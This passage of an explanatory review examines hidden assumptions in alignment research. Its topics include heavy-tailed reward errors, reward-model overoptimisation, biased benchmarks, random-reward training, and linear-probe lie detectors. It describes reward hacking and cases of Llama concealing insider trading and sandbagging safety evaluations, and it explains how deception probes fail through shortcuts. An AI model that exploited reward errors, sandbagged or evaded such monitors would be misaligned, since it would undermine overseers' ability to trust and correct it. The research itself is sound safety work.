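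True value stays near its starting level for the same reason. If $V$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.02 nats can shift its average by at most $\sqrt{2\times 0.02}=0.2$ in either direction, and a smaller budget lowers this limit.

For light-tailed errors, the best model under the penalty makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

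If the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ does not affect the distribution of $V$. With a Gaussian $V$ as above, the average true value rises by $1/\beta$ however noisy the reward is, so halving the penalty $\beta$ doubles the improvement. This calculation requires $e^{X/\beta}$ to have a finite average. For an exponential error with mean 1, that average becomes infinite once $\beta$ falls to 1, so taking $\beta$ to zero requires tails lighter than any exponential, such as Gaussian ones.

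The result for heavy tails shows that bad models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too. They worry more about set-ups that hold the KL divergence fixed, because a model can then keep raising its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, while some loss of quality in its other answers lowers its reward only slightly.

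A model like the one in the example would behave almost exactly like the original in 999 of 1,000 answers. One forum commenter replied that training could hardly produce such a model without anyone noticing the huge rewards, since they would be obvious outliers. The authors agreed and changed their description of detecting such a model from "impossible" to "difficult". They still worry about future training methods in which nobody can observe the rewards.

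### Independence of error and value

In earlier forum posts, the authors modelled training as picking at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, and assumed that $X$ and $V$ are independent. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises, the average $V$ returns to its starting level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than $V$'s, and grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential.

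The tails matter because they determine which combination of error $X$ and true value $V$ is most likely to produce a high total. With Gaussian tails, both terms are more likely to be fairly large than one is to be extreme, so a high reward usually comes with some true value. With heavy tails, a single extreme term is more likely, and if errors have the heavier tail, that term will nearly always be the error.

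Independence was defended as a reasonable toy assumption on the grounds that some properties of a research plan make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, only make people rate it higher. Commenters found this implausible. One pointed out that an expert's opinion of a plan is normally informative, but would stop being informative if the plan contained superhumanly clever manipulation. This commenter thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from dependence than from independent errors with heavy tails.

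In the later proof for KL penalties, the negative result no longer requires $X$ and $V$ to be independent. If the KL divergence is close to zero, the average of a light-tailed $V$ can't move far from its starting value, whatever the relation between $V$ and $X$. But the reassuring result for light tails still requires independence, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it.

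Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since doing no better than the original model isn't very bad. The authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", where a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They also said that independence rules out anything worse than the starting level. Without independence, worse outcomes are possible.

### Light-tailed errors that still do harm

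Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are Gaussian and average zero at every level of true value. Let $V$ be a standard Gaussian variable. If $V$ is between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. Making the reward more accurate for the best answers sounds like an improvement, but it stops true value from growing without limit under ever stricter thresholds. Very high rewards now come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average $V$ as 0. It is actually 1, because among the mediocre answers those with $V$ near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.)

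Selecting by score can also do worse than picking at random. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have scores with mean −1 and standard deviation 2. A score of 2 is 1 standard deviation above the mean for a correct answer and 1.5 for a wrong one. But a score of 10 is 9 standard deviations above the mean for a correct answer and only 5.5 for a wrong one, so an extremely high score is strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

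Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out what this means for best-of-*n* sampling. Suppose that the mean score is higher by $d$ for correct answers, while the standard deviation is larger by $s$ for wrong ones. The highest wrong score then catches up with the highest correct one after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

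$$n^\star=e^{d^2/(2s^2)} .$$

In the example above, this happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead of 2, it happens at about 3,000, so a test with 100 samples would probably miss the problem.

Dependence between the goal and the error can reverse the effect of the tail. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied a goal that is always positive and averages 1, with an error $X$ that tends to be large when the goal is small. If $P(X>t)=t^{-k}$, the average goal among outcomes with measured reward above $t$ is also about $t^{-k}$. At $t=100$, that is 0.0001 for $k=2$ and 0.000001 for $k=3$. The lighter tail is worse because an error of a given large size then occurs only when the goal is even smaller. But when the goal and error were correlated Gaussian variables and the goal had the larger variance, selecting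 for high reward still raised the goal without limit.

A safety argument therefore can't rely on light tails alone. It also needs evidence about how the error's size varies with true value.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on the chat model's text, which are more relevant to training, were close to Gaussian.

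Random sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence was so unlikely under the chat model that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

Later measurements also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores a newer reward model gave to a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. In all nine cases of its wider check, the top 20% of scores fitted a Gaussian tail, even though the rest of the distribution did not fit a Gaussian.

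These results are reassuring about the heavy-tail mechanism, but they measure $U$ instead of $X$. A light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error, though in principle heavy tails in $X$ and $V$ could cancel. The top 20% of scores also provide little evidence about outcomes with a probability of one in a trillion, which is where the example above gets its reward.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how easily a test can stop before true value starts to fall. The paper simulates best-of-*n* sampling with independent errors and a true value that has an upper limit. In theory, as *n* grows, true value approaches its maximum with Gaussian errors, levels off below it with exponential tails, and returns to its starting level with power-law tails. In the simulations with the heaviest power-law tails, true value had clearly begun to fall by 512 samples. With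 a much lighter power-law tail, it was still rising at 512, although it must eventually fall.

The same team then examined 65 combinations of a task and a real reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average. One of the reward models was Starling 7B, apparently the model whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 succeeded about 16 percentage points less often than choosing one at random.

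Gui and colleagues also tested what predicts where limiting the number of samples would help. How often the top-scoring answers were correct predicted this almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), while a measure of how far the top scores spread out did worse than guessing (AUROC 0.36). So even a perfect measurement of the score distribution would not have revealed these failures, because it leaves out which answers are correct.

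Dependence may also explain why a stand-in for true value fell under strong optimisation in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors in those experiments also tended to be bad, but they don't rule out that Gao's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they measured.

Papers also use "heavy tail" in different senses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy if many answers score near 1. A reward with an upper limit can't cause catastrophic Goodhart as Kwa and colleagues define it, so a measurement of one kind of tail can't be used as a measurement of the other.

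### Training on a heavy-tailed reward

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested how reward tails affect training. They note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tail heavy by raising the absolute value of each score from a small reward model to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers but makes extreme scores far larger. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed scores and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value.

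With a KL penalty and the transformed scores, the stronger model's score first rose and then collapsed as the language model moved further from the original. The team saw a similar pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead.

They also tried penalties based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the numerical example with the $t^{-2}$ tail, the KL cost was 0.02 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is

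$$\ln\!\left(\frac{p^2}{q}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q}\right)\approx\ln 10^6\approx 13.8\ \text{nats}.$$

With these penalties, the stronger model's score generally rose and then levelled off. The team also proved that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward bounded for some heavy tails, such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, but the proof doesn't cover power laws such as $t^{-2}$.

The experiment supports the general concern about heavy tails more than it supports the theorem. In the theorem, true value stays at its starting level while the KL divergence goes to zero, but in the experiment true value rose at first and collapsed only after the model had moved some distance. The power transform also changes the scale of the rewards, so that raising a score of 2 to the power of 8 gives 256. Because the penalty weight stays the same, part of the collapse may have happened because the penalty had become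 too weak.

The transform wouldn't affect best-of-*n* sampling, because the same answer still has the highest score. So whether a heavy tail in the scores matters depends on both the reward model and how developers use the scores.

Tails can also change during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in an untransformed reward model, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty than under a Rényi penalty. Measurements on ordinary text before training could miss such a change.

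Other kinds of reward may have heavy tails from the start. An agent that trades stocks might receive its profit as reward, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Developers could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues point out that the agent would then have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

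## Assuming that comparison data is neutral

The harm from reward errors depends on where they come from as well as how large they can get. Many experiments are designed as if it didn't matter who judged the answers, who wrote them, or whether the model had already seen the questions. Researchers who changed the source of the data often reached a weaker conclusion, and sometimes the opposite one.

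### A reward model in place of people

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. The team measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{KL}}$. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then held for 60,000.

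Under the paper's assumptions about noise, independent noise in the proxy could make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it couldn't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to systematic errors on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

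The design leaves out the gap between what judges choose and what people want. Human judges sometimes pick an answer that only looks right, whereas the gold model's choice is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The design also hides any flaw that the gold and proxy models share. If both overrate long answers, the gold score will rise as the language model learns to ramble. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

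The rise and fall doesn't seem to depend on this particular judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences instead, and studied training methods that have no separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning still fitted well. On mathematics problems, researchers can check the answers instead of relying on a judge. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* and saw overoptimization in the share of problems solved correctly.

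### Whether reward models can correct each other

The conclusion about ensembles is more fragile. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that the models make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model as the judge. They trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds, then combined their scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. To imitate human disagreement, they also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

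The two cautious rules prevented overoptimization in best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 samples, whether or not labels were flipped. Plain averaging failed when they were. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization.

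Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

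Ensembles did help to choose better summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model rated the summary chosen by a single reward model above the original model's in 85.3% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members didn't. In reinforcement learning, however, all members of an ensemble sometimes rewarded the same odd behaviour. In the human data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, but about half of the model's answers did after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, except those trained for factual accuracy, which became shorter and left out numbers.

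A simple model shows why no way of combining scores fixes this. Let member $i$ give the score $R_i = V + B + e_i$, where $V$ is the true value, $B$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own error. The three rules used by Coste and colleagues then give

$$V+B+\bar e,\qquad V+B+\min_i e_i,\qquad V+B+\bar e-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(e_i).$$

Averaging five members cuts the variance of their individual errors to a fifth if those errors are independent. But the shared bias $B$ passes through every rule unchanged and causes no disagreement that could serve as a warning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved a more general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the language model trained on it approaches the best one for the members' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

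Pretraining can't explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. All their proxies of a given size started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining makes ensembles weaker. Two other differences between the studies could explain why they disagree:

- **Label noise.** Flipping 25% of labels at random means that the better answer wins 75% of the time, so it still wins on average. People's mistakes can favour the worse answer systematically, and then every member learns the same mistake.
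- **The judge.** A gold model that has flaw $B$ passes it on through its labels and then counts it as true value.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing only the judge made ensembles look less effective. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble. When they instead used a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which heavier optimisation made the answers worse.

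Not every shared error comes from the labels, though. Lists were about as common among the answers people rejected as among those they preferred, so the reward models can't simply have copied a human taste for lists. They seem to have extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't ask people whether the lists made the answers worse, and they didn't repeat the experiment with artificial labels. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the origin of the labels.

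### Right and wrong answers by different authors

Researchers usually test a reward model by giving it a good and a bad answer and checking which one it scores higher. *RewardBench* (2024) became the most widely used collection of such tests. In its mathematics section, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. Human solutions tend to be shorter and to skip steps, so a reward model can get a high score by recognising the human style without checking the mathematics.

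Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove this shortcut. GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, and the reward model has to score the rewritten version above nine incorrect solutions written by various models. *AceMath* (2024), a study of models for mathematics, reports scores on both tests for the same reward models.

Scores should fall anyway, because there are nine wrong answers to beat instead of one. If the new wrong answers were as easy to beat as the old ones, a model that loses 1.3% of single comparisons would lose at least one of nine in at most $9\times1.3\%=11.7\%$ of problems, so it would score at least 88.3%. The third column of the table gives this minimum for each model.

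| Reward model | RewardBench maths (%) | Minimum with nine equally easy rivals (%) | RewardMATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 88.3 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 71.8 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 63.7 | 68.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | – | 10.0 |

The extra competing answers could explain the whole drop for the Qwen model, but not for the other three. Style is a likely reason for the rest, although the new wrong answers may also contain subtler errors.

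The choice of test can even change which of two models scores higher. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, which evaluates a solution step by step, scored 78.5% on the RewardBench problems, 20 points below ArmoRM. On RewardMATH it scored 51.3%, 31 points above ArmoRM. *AceMath* suggests that the human solutions may have contained too few steps for Skywork to evaluate. Anyone who used the RewardBench scores to choose between these two models for judging machine-written solutions would have picked the worse one.

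### Separating style from content

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied style directly. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, then produced each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 points to the correct answer and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version with the same mistake got 4.66.

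Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, at 70.1%. It was right 89.0% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. In that last case, it scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The bias isn't universal, since one chat model in the comparison did better when the incorrect answer was more elaborate (69.4% against 57.5%).

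The most relevant figure depends on how developers use the reward model. Best-of-*n* sampling compares answers from a single language model, which probably differ little in style, so the 74.7% matters most. At that level, the reward model is still useful, but weaker than it appears on pairs with helpful style cues. During reinforcement learning, the language model's style can change in ways that raise its score, so the cases where style and correctness conflict become much more important.

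*RM-Bench* doesn't fully remove the problem of different authors. For harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, while a different model without safety training wrote the harmful answers. Harmful requests make up 284 of the 441 safety questions, and safety was the area where most reward models scored highest. A refusal and bomb-making instructions also differ greatly in content, so the high scores may be deserved, but we can't tell from the test how much style contributed.

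The size of the drop also varies. Nemotron-340B scored 69.5% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 92.2% on RewardBench according to *ReasonGRM* (2025). Rewording the test can also lower scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found in *reWordBench* that even minor changes to the input sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult part of RewardBench.

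A benchmark for reward models should predict how well language models perform after training with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between scores on their benchmark and results after training, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

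### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the questions as well as the answers. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unreleased, real conversations with chatbots, and the team checked that the prompts didn't overlap with twenty common evaluations. In most sections, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, and the answers come from 20 models or from people. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, partly because guessing now gives 25% instead of 50%.

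The new scores predict performance in best-of-*n* sampling well. Across 113 reward models that each chose among 16 answers, the correlation with results on other tests was 0.87. The scores were much less informative about reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models. Those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, unless the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained or had learned from different prompts, in which case results were much worse. So the origin of the data still matters after researchers have made the test fairer.

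Some of the new wrong answers were also produced in a distinctive way. In the section on staying on topic, the correct answer responds to the original prompt, while the wrong ones respond to an altered prompt. The best reward model scored 98.4% there but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, where the answers were ordinary model outputs checked by a program, though the second task may be harder. That model was a newer version of the Skywork model that did best on *RM-Bench*. It averaged 84.1% on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1% for the older version, so the 2024 scores understate what later reward models can do.

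### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

Developers often train language models on mathematics using a program that rewards correct final answers, with no reward model. In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues tested how much the reward matters by assigning rewards at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points. A study that tested only correct rewards might have credited them with the whole gain, even though random rewards produced almost three quarters as much.

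Two further results suggested that the gains came from something about Qwen. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which was held after the model's release, whereas the MATH-500 problems had been public for years before it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues (not the *reWordBench* team), tested whether the model had seen the problems during its earlier training. They showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained and tested models on freshly generated problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

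The hidden assumption was that the problems were new to the model. If the model had already seen them, a rising score may show only that it is getting better at recalling solutions. New problems are clearly a better test of whether a reward improves reasoning, so this counts as a reversal for the claim that random rewards improve it. But generated problems may also differ from MATH-500 in type and difficulty, and a model that can complete the text of a problem doesn't necessarily remember the answer.

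### How training on noise can change a model

Memorisation explains why a score could rise on familiar problems, but not why random rewards would change the model in any useful direction. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer $y$ with reward $r$ becomes more likely if $r$ is above the average reward $\bar r$, and less likely if it is below. If $r$ is independent of $y$, the average update is

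$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}[r-\bar r]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ln\pi(y)]=0,$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Individual updates still move the model, but they don't favour any direction on average.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a common technique that limits how much one round of training can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, clipping keeps a token with probability 0.1 between 0.08 and 0.12. It keeps a token with probability 0.9 from falling below 0.72, but the upper limit of 1.08 never applies because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to work through problems in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues argue that doing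 this more often improved its answers.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a rival study which found that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and that random rewards can also help sufficiently strong models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also points out that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format. Leaving out the usual instruction to box the final answer can substantially change the starting score, and so the apparent gain.

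These explanations are partly compatible. Clipping or reduced variety could make a model rely more on its habits, and on familiar problems one of those habits may be recalling the answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesises that random and other uninformative rewards switch Qwen2.5-Math from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The explanations differ in what they predict for new problems, where random rewards should help if they strengthen a useful way of reasoning but not if they mainly trigger recall.

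*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the model's starting point and the prompt both matter. When two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. In another experiment, the "problems" were strings of random tokens, so the model had nothing to recall. The outcome still differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Familiarity with the training problems is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the model may still have seen the test problems.

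As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. But it reports agreement that a benchmark that predates the model can make any reward look useful.

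## Assuming that the example lies are typical

A lie detector, like a reward model, learns from examples of good and bad answers. Most researchers get the bad answers by asking a model to lie. They then assume that lying is the only difference between the two groups, and that lies told on request resemble those a model would tell without being asked.

### A probe that caught nearly every lie

Early results gave little reason to doubt either assumption. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained short role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, which concealed insider trading in one test and deliberately did badly on safety evaluations in another.

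The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The team thought probes were promising, but called their current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the released code that sets this threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the correction doesn't change it.

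In the instruction dataset used for training, the same factual statements follow both instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive, so the instruction is the only difference between an "honest" example and a "deceptive" one. A probe could therefore classify the training examples perfectly by recognising which instruction the model had received. In the insider-trading test, the model lies when its manager questions it, without being told to. This suggests that the probe learned something more general than the instruction, though the test can't show what it learned.

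### When the prompt gives away the label

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tests eight earlier probes on models that play people with false beliefs. A system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) assigns the role. One model produced the claim that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a secret Hollywood set when its role was "a staunch conspiracy theorist", but produced the claim that the landing was real when its role was a helpful assistant.

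The 15 personas include some that exist today, such as flat-earthers and astrologers, and others from fiction or history, such as a wizard from *Harry Potter* and a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a persona and once as the default assistant, which gives 8,916 answers. A persona's answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant.

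On Llama, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which prompt was used.

To remove this cue, the researchers put both answers after the persona prompt, as if the model had written both in character. The conspiracy theorist says in one version that the landing was real and in the other that it was staged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

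A third probe's score barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. This probe was trained on DolusChat, which pairs each prompt with both a truthful and a deceptive answer, so the prompt alone could not have predicted the label in training.

The two probes whose scores had collapsed under the conspiracy theorist prompt scored 0.819 and 0.991 when both answers were placed after the assistant prompt instead. There the false answer is the strange one, so strange text alone doesn't explain the collapse. The probes' failure therefore depends on how the persona prompt affects the true answer, which becomes both unlikely and contrary to the prompt's instructions.

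### Likelihood, persona and obedience

Three further datasets each reverse one property that usually goes along with truth:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and after many rounds the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with Nora.
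- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones.

The table shows the AUROC on Llama for five of the earlier probes and a new one.

| What the probe learned from | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
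| Short role-plays | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test, much like the invented probe that responded more to compliance than to truth. The exception scored 0.956 on that test, but 0 on persona belief and only 0.196 on the original persona answers.

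Compliance can't be the whole explanation. The DolusChat probe did worst on the bracket test but did well under the shared persona prompt, where true answers also break the instructions. A formatting rule and an instruction to play a role may affect activations differently. The result also depends on the model. The DolusChat probe passed the compliance test on Gemma 3 with 0.989, and the "Did you lie?" probe passed it on Gemma 4 with 0.990. So the same training dataset may produce a flawed probe on one model and a sound one on another.

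### Training a probe to ignore the shortcuts

The data for the new probe includes plain statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", and their false counterparts. It also includes questions for which the system prompt demands a wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model to always say "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then labelled honest, although it disobeys the prompt and is very unlikely. A probe that relied on compliance or likelihood would get every label wrong on these examples.

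The perfect scores on the three extra datasets are weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. The persona results are more informative, since the training data contained no personas. With the shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. A nearly identical probe without the conflicting questions scored 0.885, 0.668 and 0.215. This test isn't fully independent either, because the shared prompt also reverses likelihood and compliance. The new probe also had some weaker results, such as 0.693 for the *Harry Potter* wizard on Gemma 3.

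Gemma 4 produced a failure that none of the three shortcuts explains. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe separated the original persona answers perfectly and scored at least 0.990 on all three extra datasets, but it scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounders probably remain. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may also treat "the landing was real" as the lie, in which case the probe may be classifying the answers correctly and the label may be wrong.

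### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

The wording of an answer can be a confounder as well. Liars' Bench is a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote themselves. In one of its datasets, a model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The lies are mostly false claims not to know. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted 125 such denials among Llama's 139 lies, but only 135 among its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that calls every denial a lie therefore has an AUROC of

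$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{125}{139}+\tfrac{1865}{2000}\right)\approx 0.916$$

without looking at any activations. (For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't.)

Al Zami and colleagues tested persona directions, which they made by having the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracting the average activation for the honest ones from the average for the deceptive ones. A direction built from characters who deny or admit knowledge flagged 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know.

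The team then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The three main persona directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, while the range for random directions extended to 0.733. Random directions probably score this well because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, and a direction can separate the replies by question. So 0.5 is too low a baseline in this setting. On the full dataset, random directions reached 0.926.

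A different direction did better, one that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. On the identical replies, it scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. It was barely above that range on Qwen, and it failed on Gemma, where the team had only 34 lies. So activations can contain evidence of a lie that the text lacks, but the usual examples don't reliably train a probe to find it. Wording doesn't fully explain the results either, because one ordinary persona direction also scored above the random range on Mistral.

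A high AUROC on this dataset didn't make a probe usable. An instruction-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama's answers, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it detected none of the 139 lies.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Even a probe that doesn't rely on any shortcut may have learned only about lies told on request. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) use a lie detector to decide which answers need an expensive reviewer. The DolusChat prompts in their experiments contain an awkward fact (for example, that a museum's prized vase is probably a fake) and a question from someone who would want to know it.

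The team had Llama models write truthful and deceptive answers to these prompts. Most of the deceptive answers followed an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of the 8B model's 2,979 deceptive test answers and 122 of the 70B model's 2,928 came without one.

The AUROC for all lies together was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. If a share $w$ of the lies is unprompted, this pooled figure is a weighted average,

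$$A_{\text{pooled}} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{prompted}} + w\,A_{\text{unprompted}},$$

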